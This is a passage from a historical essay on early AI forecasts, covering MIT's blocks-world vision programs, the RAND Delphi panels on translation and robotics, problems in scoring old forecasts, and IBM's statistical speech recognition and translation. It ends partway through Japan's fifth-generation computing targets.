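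Guzman-Arenas concluded that a program could separate objects by shape alone, without knowing what they were. This was an advance on matching a short list of models, but it applied to drawings that already showed the right lines. SEE also made mistakes on some clean drawings. In one example, it separated a row of blocks correctly but missed an inner cube when Guzman-Arenas added another block at the end. The MIT group later found that SEE often failed on repetitive patterns such as walls, where neighbouring blocks share many edges.

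Missing lines caused more trouble. If two cubes are painted and lit alike, the boundary between a face of the front cube and a face of the back one may be too faint to detect, and the two faces then become a single region. Both cubes' other faces have links to that region, so SEE can merge the cubes into one object, even if each link is reasonable given the incomplete drawing.

Guzman-Arenas had planned for this. One program would remove shadows, another would mark places where a line was probably missing, and a third would check those places closely in the original picture. At the end of 1968 he described these parts of the system as proposed but unfinished.

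### Three white cubes

The group soon learned how hard it was to get a good line drawing from a camera. Arnold Griffith, one of its students, measured the brightness across a scene of three dull white cubes on a dark background, with one lamp above. This was about as favourable as a real scene could be. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *1968–1969 Progress Report*, described what he found:

- An outer edge against the dark background gave a simple, sudden change.
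- An inner edge between two white faces often gave only a weak signal, or a highlight so narrow that a coarse scan could miss it.
- The top of a lower cube reflected the bright face of the cube above, even though the paint was dull.
- A crack between two cubes, a spot of dirt on a corner and the borders of shadows also produced changes in brightness.

A program that accepted every change as an edge would therefore have drawn the dirt and shadows, while one that accepted only strong changes would have missed some real edges. Griffith and a colleague, Annette Herskovits, separately studied how edges appear in such pictures. Their detection methods were probably good enough for practical use when all the edges were known in advance to be straight. Minsky and Papert still called the history of edge-finding programs "long and inconclusive".

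The equipment was not the main difficulty. The group's camera could measure brightness over a range of 4,096 to 1 and detect differences of about one part in 64. Minsky and Papert did not expect much from faster special hardware, because their programs spent about as much time interpreting the scene as processing the image. They also doubted that anyone knew what such hardware should do.

They wrote that past attempts at scene analysis had, with very few exceptions, been "rather fruitless". They blamed the usual order of work, in which a program removed noise from the picture, strengthened its features, extracted edges and corners, grouped these into objects and named the objects. Each stage passed its mistakes to the next. If each of the five stages were right 90% of the time and errors were independent, the whole sequence would be right only about 59% of the time.

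Better programs for each stage could reduce the errors but not remove them, because some questions cannot be answered at the stage where they arise. Whether a faint line is an edge or a reflection may depend on which object it belongs to, and the program has not identified the object yet. Minsky and Papert gave the example of a picture hanging on a wall, where a program with no information about what a picture frame means might search the room for the objects shown in the picture.

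They called the usual arrangement "horizontal" and proposed a "vertical" one, in which later stages could make earlier ones re-examine the image. Griffith had a working program that did this in a small way. After a first pass found some of the edges, it used parallel lines and incomplete shapes to work out where others might be. This left tens of places to check instead of thousands, so the program had time to run a slow, sensitive test at each one.

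Minsky and Papert's criticism of one-way processing was convincing for the systems they had examined, and Griffith's program was evidence that returning to an earlier stage could help. But it was weak evidence about real rooms, because the program guessed missing lines from the regular shapes of blocks, and an object like a crumpled coat gives few such clues. Minsky and Papert admitted that they did not yet have enough experience of vertical systems to discuss them in general.

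Another student, Patrick Winston, wrote a program that learned to recognise structures made of blocks. A teacher showed it an arch, then a similar structure in which the two supports touched, and told it that the second was not an arch. The program compared its descriptions of the two and added the rule that the supports must not touch. Minsky and Papert thought this was a major advance in machine learning. But the program learned from descriptions of blocks and their relations, the kind that SEE produced, so it could not learn to find the blocks in a poor image.

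The group also forecast, in its report for 1967–68, that "some time in 1969" it would show the computer a structure made of children's blocks and have it build a working copy. The next report, which covered some work up to February 1970, described programs that went from a camera image to the recognition of simple structures, but it did not report such a demonstration. By 1973 the group had demonstrated a machine that handled several blocks when some partly hid others. This was progress towards the forecast, but it came later than expected and still involved only blocks.

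### From blocks to a desk top

Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, chose more useful targets. They wanted a system that could analyse a desk top littered with books, pens and telephones, guide work on an assembly line, or steer a mobile robot over unfamiliar ground. They said that current systems were not ready for any of these tasks and worked well only with very simple objects in lighting that caused few shadows or reflections. They also wrote that they "scarcely understand textures at all", although Papert had listed texture four years earlier among the first measurements that the summer program would make.

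To fix this, the MIT researchers proposed a fuller version of the vertical system, which they now called "heterarchical". Separate modules would look for lines, group regions or match models, and each could treat the information it received as possibly wrong. If SEE failed on a brick wall, for example, it would report that the scene was repetitive, and a controlling program could then call a module for repeated patterns. The blackboard in the speech system Hearsay-II later served a similar purpose. The researchers had not yet decided how to settle disagreements between modules, so they planned to have one program control them all.

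David Waltz, another member of the group, meanwhile made the analysis of line drawings much more reliable. He built on work by David Huffman and Maxwell Clowes, who had studied what each line in a drawing could represent. In the simplest version, a line is a convex edge, like the outer edge of a box, a concave edge, like the line where a wall meets the floor, or the edge of an object that hides something behind it. The last kind has two labels, depending on which side is hidden, so each line has four possible labels and the three lines that meet in an arrow-shaped junction have 4³ = 64 combinations. If exactly three flat faces meet at every corner, only three of the 64 can occur.

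A line must also have the same label at both ends. A program can therefore list the possible label combinations at each corner, delete any that disagree with every possibility at a neighbouring corner, and repeat until nothing changes. In the drawing of a single cube, the outer edges hide the background. An arrow whose two outer lines are such edges must have a convex shaft, so the three inner edges are all convex. The fork where they meet is therefore the corner of a block and not the far corner of a room, although the two can look the same on paper.

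Waltz (1972), in *Generating Semantic Descriptions from Drawings of Scenes with Shadows*, extended the method to drawings with shadows and accidental alignments. Waltz found that the rules for combining lines were so restrictive that his program could often work out what each line meant almost directly, even though it had more kinds of line to consider. Shadows, which earlier researchers had tried to avoid, now supplied useful information about the scene.

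The method explained why many of SEE's rules worked, but it too needed a good line drawing of flat-sided objects. Many lines in a photograph of an office are only marks on a surface, which do not fit Waltz's list of labels. If the program gives such a line one of the permitted labels, the error can spread to neighbouring lines. *Computer Interpretation of Imperfect Line Data as a Three-Dimensional Scene* (1970), from Stanford, addressed the related problem of incomplete drawings, but it also covered only flat-sided solids.

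### The milestones of 1973

By June 1973 Minsky and Papert believed they had "a very firm understanding" of the problems of the blocks world and proposed to move to natural scenes. They listed several milestones and wrote that they would be surprised if any took as much as three years. They were most confident about a machine that could follow an instruction, worded like speech, to find a diode on a circuit board that was probably defective, check it and replace it if necessary.

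They defined this target unusually well. The machine was not allowed a diagram of the board or special marks on it, such as the magnetic characters on cheques. The instruction had to be in English that an ordinary technician would accept as natural. They were firmly committed to this milestone because they were sure it was "in the state of the art", even though their existing system could see only flat-sided objects with uniform faces.

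Another milestone was a robot that could make a cup of instant coffee. The student Robert Woodham wrote a more detailed proposal, in which the cups, pot, sugar and cream could be anywhere on a table and the robot would have to watch the rising edge of the liquid as it poured. He believed the group could easily modify its vision system for these objects, but planned to start with flat-sided cups and pots. Other milestones included describing a cartoon in words and warning a person who came too close to the edge of a platform.

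The three years ended in June 1976, and no machine could yet carry out the circuit-board instruction under the stated conditions. In one respect this was a worse forecast than the summer memo, because Minsky and Papert had seven more years of evidence when they made it. They acknowledged in the same proposal that years of work had shown no single method of finding lines would be enough in realistic surroundings. They evidently thought that combining many specialised methods would deal with the problem. They guessed that intelligence had many subsystems, but fewer than an Apollo mission, and that their laboratory had already considered a significant fraction of them.

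Berthold Horn, who helped direct the group's vision work, later wrote that image analysis had turned out not to be a simple extension of optics or of some known part of computer science. He described "a long history of frustrations" with borrowed techniques and with clever solutions that worked only for special cases.

### Offices and rooms

In 1973 Waltz was interested in the interiors of offices, homes, hospitals and schools. Such rooms have some helpful regularities. For instance, many of their edges are vertical, which can help a program guess where a missing line should be. But rooms also contain curved, patterned and soft objects, and a program designed for blocks has no description of them.

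Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked until 1972 on Shakey, a mobile robot that moved through rooms they had furnished with large, plain blocks and wedges. In the mid-1970s Jay Tenenbaum, Harry Barrow and Thomas Garvey, also at SRI, turned to pictures of real offices. They stopped trying to find every edge first and used facts about the objects. To find a telephone, for example, a program could look for a large horizontal surface at desk height, then search only that surface for something of the right colour and size.

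This strategy reduced the search and used the kind of knowledge that Minsky and Papert had found missing from one-way systems. The SRI programs could find familiar objects in the office scenes for which their builders had prepared them. Garvey's program used colour and also measurements of distance, which a photograph does not provide. For each new kind of object, somebody had to work out which features distinguished it from everything else likely to be in the room. A program built to find desks, chairs and telephones could not name an umbrella, just as Harpy could not transcribe a sentence outside its grammar.

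## What expert lists and panels predicted, 1960 to 1975

Most of the forecasters discussed so far judged only the task they worked on. A few people compared several tasks, and some researchers polled panels of experts about long lists of possible inventions. These comparisons are useful because the same people had to put the tasks in order at the same date.

### Forecasters who compared tasks

In *Sophistication in Computers: A Disagreement* (1962), John Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge, the designer of Pandemonium, argued about whether pattern recognition has general methods. The answer matters for forecasting because progress in reading letters is a reason to expect progress in recognising speech and pictures only if the same methods work for all of them.

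When the two men estimated how long chess would take, the one who doubted general methods gave it a year or so, and the one who believed in them gave it at least three. Both positions make sense, because someone who expects no general theory can still think that a good programmer will soon solve a particular problem, while someone who wants a general method has to allow time to find it.

If they meant strong play, both estimates were too short. Thirteen years later Arthur Samuel, who wrote a well-known checkers program, thought the best chess programs were hardly better than a reasonably good amateur. His *Artificial Intelligence, Speech Recognition and other Esoteric Uses of Computers* (1975), a talk for a general audience, also compared scene analysis, translation and speech.

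Samuel began with a bad forecast of his own. In 1947 he and some colleagues at the University of Illinois needed publicity for a computer they had not yet built. The world checkers champion was due to play a match in nearby Kankakee, so Samuel agreed to write a program to beat him, which he thought would be easy. After 28 years his program had managed one draw against a champion, who was not playing very carefully, and Samuel called his younger self "wildly over optimistic".

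Samuel was more careful about vision. A television camera measures the light at about 250,000 points 30 times a second, and a program has to reduce these 7.5 million measurements a second to the few numbers that steer a car or move a mechanical arm. Samuel thought people manage this with knowledge they hardly notice using. To work out who is in the front row of a group photograph, they rely on the usual sizes of adults and children and assume that a head with no visible body belongs to someone standing behind. They also assume that people stand on a floor. Samuel said that early researchers had overlooked this because it was so obvious, although Roberts had built the same assumption into his blocks program in 1963.

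By 1975 a computer-controlled arm had assembled a simple water pump from parts scattered on a table. The arm needed a million-dollar computer, and Samuel thought the cost might fall sooner than people expected. He did not say when the cost would fall, or when a machine would be able to make sense of a group photograph.

He said automatic translation had failed and researchers had given it up "at least for the time". He thought speech understanding had a long way to go but was "only a matter of time", and he expected the ARPA programme to reach its 1,000-word target. The programme's Harpy system reached it the following year.

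Samuel blamed the early failures in both fields on the same mistake. Translation researchers had worked with vocabulary and syntax when they needed the cultural knowledge that a writer shares with readers, and speech researchers had tried to recognise sounds when they needed to understand sentences. Yet he considered speech recognition only a matter of time and translation a failure, probably because he was comparing different forms of the tasks. ARPA's speech systems had to handle requests on one restricted subject, whereas he judged translation by what a good human translator does with any text. Translation was also feasible when restricted to one subject. In 1977 a Canadian system called METEO began regularly translating weather forecasts from English into French.

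Samuel was also interested in speech because he thought voice input would force designers to replace their jargon with plain English, which would let ordinary people use computers for letters, appointments, bank balances and grocery orders. He was right about what people would want from a computer, but they did not need voice input to get it. Home computers with keyboards were on sale within two years of the talk, long before any machine could take dictation from the general public.

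### How the RAND panels worked

The best-known attempt to pool expert opinion was made at the RAND Corporation in 1963 and early 1964. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a Delphi study with six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. They never meet, which should reduce the influence of good speakers and famous experts.

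The science panel went through four rounds, about two months apart.

1. Gordon and Helmer asked members to list inventions and breakthroughs that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. They edited the answers into 49 items.
2. For each item, members divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods, according to how likely they thought it was that the item would arrive in each. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to find the year by which each member gave the item an even chance.
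3. They told the panel which items had a reasonable consensus and invited objections. For some of the others, they asked members for new dates and for the reasons behind unusual ones.
4. They reported the majority view and some of the minority's reasons, and asked for dates again.

If a member in the second round gave an invention a 20% chance of arriving before 1968, 60% between 1968 and 1972, and 20% later or never, the cumulative chance reached 50% in 1970, halfway through the middle period. Gordon and Helmer then took the median of all members' 50% years. They measured disagreement by the quartiles, the dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers.

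They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of those who answered worked for RAND or advised it. The 82 comprised 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists, nine social scientists, five writers, four operations analysts and one military officer. The outsiders included Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke, the physicist Dennis Gabor, the mathematician Richard Hamming and a "Warren W. Weaver", who may be the Weaver who wrote the 1949 memorandum on translation.

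This was a distinguished group, but probably few of its members had worked on translation or speech. Gordon and Helmer also counted answers from volunteers who belonged to other panels. One respondent complained that he would rather have one expert's opinion than the opinions of several experts diluted by a crowd of incompetent guessers. The membership kept changing too. On average, only 14 or 15 people answered each questionnaire. Nearly half of the science panel's participants answered only once, so they never saw what the group thought of their reasons, and for them the study was an ordinary survey.

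### Two forecasts for translation

Translation was the only one of the four tasks that the panels dated directly, and two panels did so. The science panel gave "Automated language translators" a median date of 1972. The automation panel sensibly gave a later date to a more demanding item, "Automatic language translator — correct grammar". Its median must lie between 1974 and 1979, because Gordon and Helmer listed each panel's items in order of median date and this one falls between items with those dates.

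Two patterns in the answers suggest how confident the members were. When the median forecast for an event was *x* years away, the quartiles were typically about two-thirds of *x* and five-thirds of *x* years away. The median for automated translators was eight years away, which would put the quartiles at about 1969 and 1977. The date by which members were 90% sure an event would happen was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date by which they were 50% sure. On that pattern, they would have been 90% sure of having automated translators by about 1978.

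The science panel apparently never discussed its date for automatic translators. Members were not asked to date translators again in the third and fourth rounds, so the item was probably one of the ten on which the panel already agreed. Gordon and Helmer invited objections to these ten, but they spent the later rounds collecting reasons for and against matters that divided the panel, such as drugs that change personality. Bar-Hillel had published his case against high-quality automatic translation four years earlier, and this procedure gave members little occasion to consider it.

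A single sceptic would not have changed the median either. If seven of 15 members give dates before 1972, one gives 1972 and seven give later dates, the median is 1972. It stays the same if one of the last group changes 1980 to "never". Gordon and Helmer accepted a version of this objection. They intended to reject an unusual opinion only after its holder had failed to defend it before the panel, and they admitted that they should have pressed harder for reasons. An extra round would have helped only if someone had explained why a translator needs to know the size of a box.

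Agreement between experts is weak evidence that they are right. When the panels reconsidered an item, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to 60% of its original length for the science panel and 73% for the automation panel. Part of this narrowing probably came from better arguments, but some must have come from clearer wording, the change in membership, or a wish not to stand out. Gordon and Helmer did not claim to know how much each contributed.

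The automation panel also placed more of its items between 1975 and 1984 than in any other ten-year period. Its choice of the late 1970s for grammatical translation may therefore have had less to do with translation itself than with a tendency to put anything that seemed possible but unfinished in that period.

Two years after the RAND report, the ALPAC committee found no predictable prospect of useful machine translation. Its members had examined one technology in detail, whereas the RAND panels had to estimate dates for dozens of inventions, each described in a few words. The committee's judgement was much more accurate over the following decade.

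### What the other items left open

No final list included a machine that reads ordinary print, although Bar-Hillel had thought that even partly automated translation depended on one. The automation panel's second-round list seems to have included a phonetic typewriter, the modest form of dictation machine that David and Olson had in mind, but its final list did not. Gordon and Helmer dropped some questions that seemed unimportant and had produced very different answers, and the question about the phonetic typewriter may have been one of them.

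Gordon and Helmer's item closest to reading and scene understanding was about when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. It replaced an earlier question about when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. In the last round, they specified that "comprehend" meant only responding to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. Between the last two rounds, the median forecast moved from 1995 to 1990, and the later quartile from 2025 to 2000. The later quartile for the original question had been "never".

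Gordon and Helmer presented this as a success for clear wording, and for the last change it probably was. But the first change also altered what the panel was predicting, since a person could reasonably believe that a machine will pass an IQ test in 1990 and that none will ever be the most significant intelligence on earth. The panel may have agreed more because passing an IQ test was an easier target. Thomas Evans at MIT had already written a program that solved geometric analogy questions of the kind used in such tests, although he gave it the drawings as lists of lines and curves, so it did not have to read the page.

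A minority of the panel expected this machine within 20 years, before 1984, apparently because they thought researchers would have solved pattern recognition in general by then. This view agreed with the side of Kelly and Selfridge's argument that believed in general methods. In 1973 MIT's vision system was still limited to plain, flat-sided objects.

Two more items would need a machine to understand its surroundings. The automation panel put widespread use of robots for jobs such as refuse collection and housework between 1979 and 1990, and automated highways with "adaptive automobile autopilots" between 1990 and 2010. It expected grammatical translation first, then household robots, then self-driving cars. The order is hard to test because the items combine easy and hard forms of a task. For example, a car on an automated highway can follow a cable under the road, but a car on an ordinary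 street has to recognise a child behind a parked van.

### Prototype dates and human-level intelligence

The RAND panels gave one date for each invention, so it is unclear which stage of development they meant. In the Delphi study reported in *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), panel members gave separate dates for a prototype and a commercial version of each hypothetical product. One of the four researchers was Jay Tenenbaum, whose group at SRI was soon working on getting computers to find telephones in pictures of offices.

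Giving separate dates for a prototype and a product is an improvement for tasks like these. Harpy understood connected sentences in 1976, but the first widely sold program for continuous dictation, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, came out in 1997. A forecast of "speech recognition by 1980" is close to the first date but 17 years before the second. Separate dates don't remove the problem entirely, because Harpy accepted only sentences in its grammar, while Dragon NaturallySpeaking accepted free dictation. The panel would have had to give both dates for the same form of the task.

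In 1972 Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when a computing system would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. He reported the answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). Most chose 20 years, 50 years or more than 50 years.

A machine with human-level intelligence could presumably read, translate, take dictation and describe a room, so each of those abilities should arrive no later than human-level intelligence itself. They could arrive much earlier, and someone who expected human-level intelligence after 2022 could still expect good translation by 1980. The answers do show that this group, polled at almost the same time as Minsky and Papert proposed their three-year milestones, generally did not think machines were about to match people.

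### Choosing an outcome date

The table sets the relevant forecasts beside what happened. Each outcome depends on a choice, which the last column explains.

| Forecast | Expected date | Outcome date | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND science panel: automated language translators | 1972 | 1997 | Free translation appeared on the web, where anyone could use it without an editor |
| RAND automation panel: translator with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | About 2016 | Translation by neural networks came into wide use and made fluent sentences normal |
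| Samuel: ARPA's 1,000-word speech system | By 1976 | 1976 | Harpy met the written target |
| RAND automation panel: widespread robot services | Between 1979 and 1990 | Partly met from 2002 | Robot vacuum cleaners became common, but each did one chore |
| RAND automation panel: machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2020s at the earliest | General systems began to answer printed questions with diagrams, but the item names no test |
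| RAND automation panel: automated highways and car autopilots | Between 1990 and 2010 | 2020, for cars only | A taxi service without drivers opened to the public in Phoenix, Arizona |
| Michie's survey: adult human-level intelligence | Mostly 20 years or more from 1972 | Disputed | The question names no test |

The only forecast that came true on time was Samuel's, about an ARPA-sponsored project that had a written target and one year left to run. He could see how far the project's systems had got. The RAND panels had to guess what someone would build and how to interpret their own questions.

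The accuracy of the forecast in the first row depends heavily on the scoring rule. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a RAND article, counted translators among the predictions that had come true. By that rule, a forecast is correct if the invention exists when someone checks. A later chart comparing the study's dates with the actual ones puts automated translators in 2015, 43 years later than forecast.

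Neither verdict follows from the item's wording. In the literal sense, "automated language translators" already existed. The Air Force's translation centre in Ohio began full operation in February 1964, about a month after the last RAND questionnaires, although people still edited all its output. If that counts, the forecast date was eight years too late. The date of 2015 must be based on a high standard of quality or convenience, since free web translation had been available for 18 years by then.

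Gordon and Helmer told the science panel to date gradual inventions from the time when their effect on society would no longer be negligible. Neither verdict uses this rule, but the table follows it in choosing 1997. In December of that year AltaVista, a popular search engine, began to offer free translation, and people who would never have paid a translator could get the gist of a foreign page. By this measure, computer translation arrived 25 years later than the panel forecast. Someone could argue for 2006, when Google opened its translation service, or for a date before 1997 based on government use, but no plausible reading of the rule gives 1972, when computer translation had a few institutional users and almost no effect on anyone else.

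Bauman did not treat timing errors consistently. The population panel had expected about eight billion people by 2100, and she judged this forecast wrong by about 80 years because the world had 7.8 billion in 2020. Yet she counted the translators as a success although they were decades late. She also credited the study with "grammar assistants", perhaps because she read the automation panel's item, a translator with correct grammar, as two separate predictions.

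"Correct grammar" is also a poor target because a grammatical translation can have the wrong meaning. In Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen," a program could place the toy box in a writing pen instead of a playpen, and the translation would still count as a success by the panel's wording.

Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for the exact date of something that was bound to happen gradually. They thought some ambiguity was unavoidable, because respondents would not put up with questions written like contracts. ARPA's 1971 speech target is a partial counterexample, because a short list of requirements was enough to make it possible to score.

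### The limits of scoring old forecasts

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a group of judges decide which had arrived in time, and they found that fewer than half had. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

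Albright's explanation largely reconciles this with the poor record on translation and vision. Computers and communications had been getting steadily cheaper and more powerful, and a forecaster in 1967 could extend those trends, which helps predict how many businesses will use computers. It did not help with translation in the 1960s, because nobody could infer the quality of a translated sentence from the cost of a calculation. A high score for "computers" as a category is therefore little evidence about how well people forecast what computers would be able to read, hear or see.

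Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the Open Philanthropy Project, re-examined some of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts and found that vague wording made many of them hard to score with confidence. Judges have to decide what terms like "general use" and "widespread" mean, and they can decide differently, as happened with the translators. Averaging their verdicts gives a precise percentage but doesn't make the original forecast any clearer. Forecasting surveys and tournaments since 2016 have tried to avoid this ambiguity by stating in advance what would count.

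In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser found a real period of excessive optimism from about 1956 to 1973, but also found that later writers often exaggerated it by repeating the same few striking predictions. People remember confident forecasts that failed and forget cautious ones that held up, such as Lindgren's on continuous speech. A historian who scores only the remembered forecasts will therefore underestimate how accurate early researchers were.

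Selective quotation can easily misrepresent the RAND report. In their sketch of the world of 1984, Gordon and Helmer wrote, without qualification, that automatic translating machines would be improving communication around the world. Elsewhere they warned readers not to place much trust in any of the predictions, because the panels were small, their members varied in expertise and nobody could foresee breakthroughs. Quoting only part of Samuel's talk could also mislead, because he was optimistic about speech and sceptical about translation within the space of a few minutes.

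## How the tasks were mastered by learning from examples, 1976 to 2016

The SRI office programs, Harpy and the Georgetown translation programs depended on descriptions, grammars or rules that people had written. By 2016 the leading programs for all four tasks learned from large numbers of examples instead. Few early forecasters had expected this, although Bledsoe and Browning had taught a program to recognize letters from examples in 1959, and Fry's machine had used the frequencies of pairs of sounds.

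### The noisy-channel rule

The change began with speech recognition. In 1972 IBM set up a group to recognise continuous speech, because it worried that computers would become fast enough for every existing use and wanted a task that needed more computing. Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that he joined the group for a summer job and was soon running it.

He and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses on information theory, which deals with sending messages over unreliable lines, and they treated speech as such a message. The speaker has a sentence in mind, the voice and microphone turn it into a noisy signal, and the recogniser has to work back to the sentence. In 1987 members of the group began to treat translation the same way, pretending that a French author had thought of an English sentence and that it had come out in French.

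If *f* is the French sentence and *e* is a possible English original, the noisy-channel rule is:

choose the sentence *e* that maximises P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*).

The translation program looks for the *e* with the highest probability given *f*, written P(*e* | *f*). By Bayes' theorem, this probability equals P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*) / P(*f*). The program can ignore P(*f*) because it is the same for every English candidate.

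The first factor, P(*e*), is the probability that someone would write this English sentence. It comes from what IBM's researchers called the language model, which they could estimate from English text alone. The second factor, P(*f* | *e*), is the probability that a translator would turn this English sentence into the French one. In speech recognition, *f* is the recorded sound and the second factor comes from an acoustic model.

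Suppose the program has to translate "Lincoln était un bon avocat". The French word *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". The numbers in this table are invented.

| English candidate | P(*e*), in billionths | P(*f* given *e*) | Product, in billionths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln was a good lawyer | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Lincoln was a good avocado | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Lincoln good was a lawyer | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.00002 |

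The second factor is slightly higher for "avocado", because French has other words for people who practise law but hardly any other word for an avocado. The language model outweighs this difference by giving that candidate a very low probability, since people very rarely write that a president was a good avocado. It also gives a low probability to the third candidate, which has the right words in the wrong order.

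A typical language model of the period predicted each word from only the two words before it. In translating "Il a mangé un bon avocat" ("He ate a good avocado"), it would score the last word using only "a good". "Avocat" also means "lawyer", and "a good lawyer" is the more common phrase, so the program would probably write that he ate a good lawyer. Bar-Hillel had warned about this kind of smooth mistranslation.

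### IBM's speech recogniser

For speech, IBM's group used hidden Markov models to supply the second factor. Such a model represents a word as a chain of states that correspond roughly to its sounds. At each moment, it assigns probabilities to the speaker staying in the current state or moving to the next, and to each sound the state can produce. The states are "hidden" because the machine receives only the sounds and has to infer the states from them. A slow speaker stays longer in each state, so the model can fit fast and slow versions of the same word.

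A program estimates all these probabilities from recordings of known sentences. IBM's system converted each hundredth of a second of sound into one of 200 symbols, then searched for the word sequence most likely to have produced those symbols.

James Baker's Dragon system at Carnegie Mellon, one of Harpy's forerunners, had used hidden Markov models during the ARPA programme. Jelinek recalls Dragon as "clearly the best" of the ARPA recognisers. His view is partisan, since Harpy was the system that met ARPA's target, but later speech researchers adopted Dragon's method.

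IBM's group also started with an artificial grammar, which produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." In about 1978 it moved on to real sentences from IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The group needed a language model for these sentences, and its members assumed that the right one would come from English grammar. Stan Petrick, one of the linguists assigned to the group, told them not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar", but he never made one.

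John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, suggested counting three-word sequences, or trigrams, instead. If "a good" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "a good lawyer" occurs five times, the estimated probability of "lawyer" after "a good" is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

A vocabulary of 5,000 words can form 125 billion trigrams, and most of the sensible ones never occur in any collection the group could obtain. A simple count would give these a probability of zero, and the recogniser would get them wrong whenever someone said them. The group therefore took a weighted average of three estimates, one based on the two previous words, one on the previous word only and one on how common the word was overall. This method didn't need a list of every phrase, which Weaver had seen in 1949 that nobody could make.

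The researchers handled the influence of neighbouring sounds in a similar way, using different models for a sound depending on the sounds before and after it. The "d" in "dee" therefore no longer had to match the "d" in "doo". With about 50 sounds, a separate model for every combination would have required 50³ = 125,000 models, so a program grouped combinations that affected a sound in similar ways.

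IBM's speech recognition group had promised management a system that worked almost in real time by 1984, and it delivered Tangora on time. Tangora had to learn each user's voice, and the user had to pause between words. Like ARPA's target of 1971, the group's promise was a forecast a few years ahead for a stated vocabulary and a fixed kind of speech.

### The return of the decoding idea

To use the same rule for translation, IBM's researchers needed many sentences paired with their translations. The Canadian parliament publishes its debates in English and French, and the government supplied about 100 million words of English with the matching French. A program that compared sentence lengths extracted about three million pairs, and roughly 99% of them were correctly matched.

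*A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) describes how a program worked out which French word translated which English one, though nobody had marked the pairs.

1. It began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word.
2. For each pair of sentences, it considered possible ways of matching the words and weighted each by its current probability.
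3. It used these weights to count how often each English word matched each French one, and replaced the old probabilities with the new ones.
4. It repeated the second and third steps.

If *le* often appears opposite "the" while the surrounding words change, its share grows with each round. After training on 40,000 pairs of sentences, the program gave "the" a 61% chance of becoming *le* and an 18% chance of becoming *la*. It also learned that "not" usually produces two French words, *ne* and *pas*. For "hear" it gave *bravo* a probability of 99%. That is not the usual translation, but it was right for parliamentary debates, where English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" when French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

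In a separate test of the language model, the researchers cut up 38 short English sentences and had a program put the words back in order using only trigrams. It restored 24 sentences exactly and put another eight in a different order that kept the meaning. The other six came out as nonsense, such as "In our missions research organization has two."

To test translation, the researchers limited the program to 1,000 English and 1,700 French words and gave it 73 sentences it had not seen. They sorted the results themselves.

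| Result | Share of 73 sentences |
|---|---|
| Same words as the official translation | 5% |
| Same meaning in other words | 25% |
| A legitimate translation with a different meaning | 18% |
| Good English but a wrong translation | 15% |
| Ungrammatical | 37% |

Brown and colleagues counted the first three groups, or 48%, as reasonable. Correcting all the output took 776 keystrokes, while typing the official translations would have taken 1,916. These results are much better evidence than IBM's 1954 demonstration, even though they look worse, because in 1954 the builders had chosen the sentences and written the dictionary to fit them.

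Many specialists rejected the statistical approach. When the group submitted its first results to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer wrote that experts had recognised it as mistaken by 1950 and that "the crude force of computers is not science". Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1969 view that the "probability of a sentence" was "an entirely useless" notion, and writes that most experts on language and artificial intelligence agreed. According to Hutchins's *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, statistical translation was absent from the early 1960s until IBM's project at the end of the 1980s.

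Brown and colleagues argued that the real obstacles had been weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, not the theoretical objections, and the figures support this. By their estimate, computers were about 100,000 times as fast as in 1950, and the Canadian debates contained about a hundred times as much text as Georgetown's translation project had typed by 1961. Bar-Hillel's objection to deriving rules from texts stopped being convincing as collections of text grew, but the good lawyer example shows that he was still right to object to errors in translations that read smoothly.

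In 1995 Hutchins was still cautious. He had seen many new theories do well on small samples and disappoint on a larger scale, and he listed statistical methods among the latest. He also thought the public would not be satisfied for much longer with the poor translations that cheap software produced. He underestimated the demand for even rough translations, which became clear soon afterwards when people could get them free.

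### Forecasts from Japan

In October 1981 Japan announced a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason with knowledge and deal with people through speech, writing and pictures. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, lists its targets:

- **Translation:** a system for several languages with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. People would do the remaining 10%, and the total cost would be at most 30% of that of human translation.
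- **Speech:** among other things, a phonetic typewriter that would grow from a few hundred words to 10,000 and correct its errors by analysing the meaning of the text.
- **Pictures:** a system to store about 100,000 images, analyse a new one in a few seconds and retrieve one within a tenth of a second.

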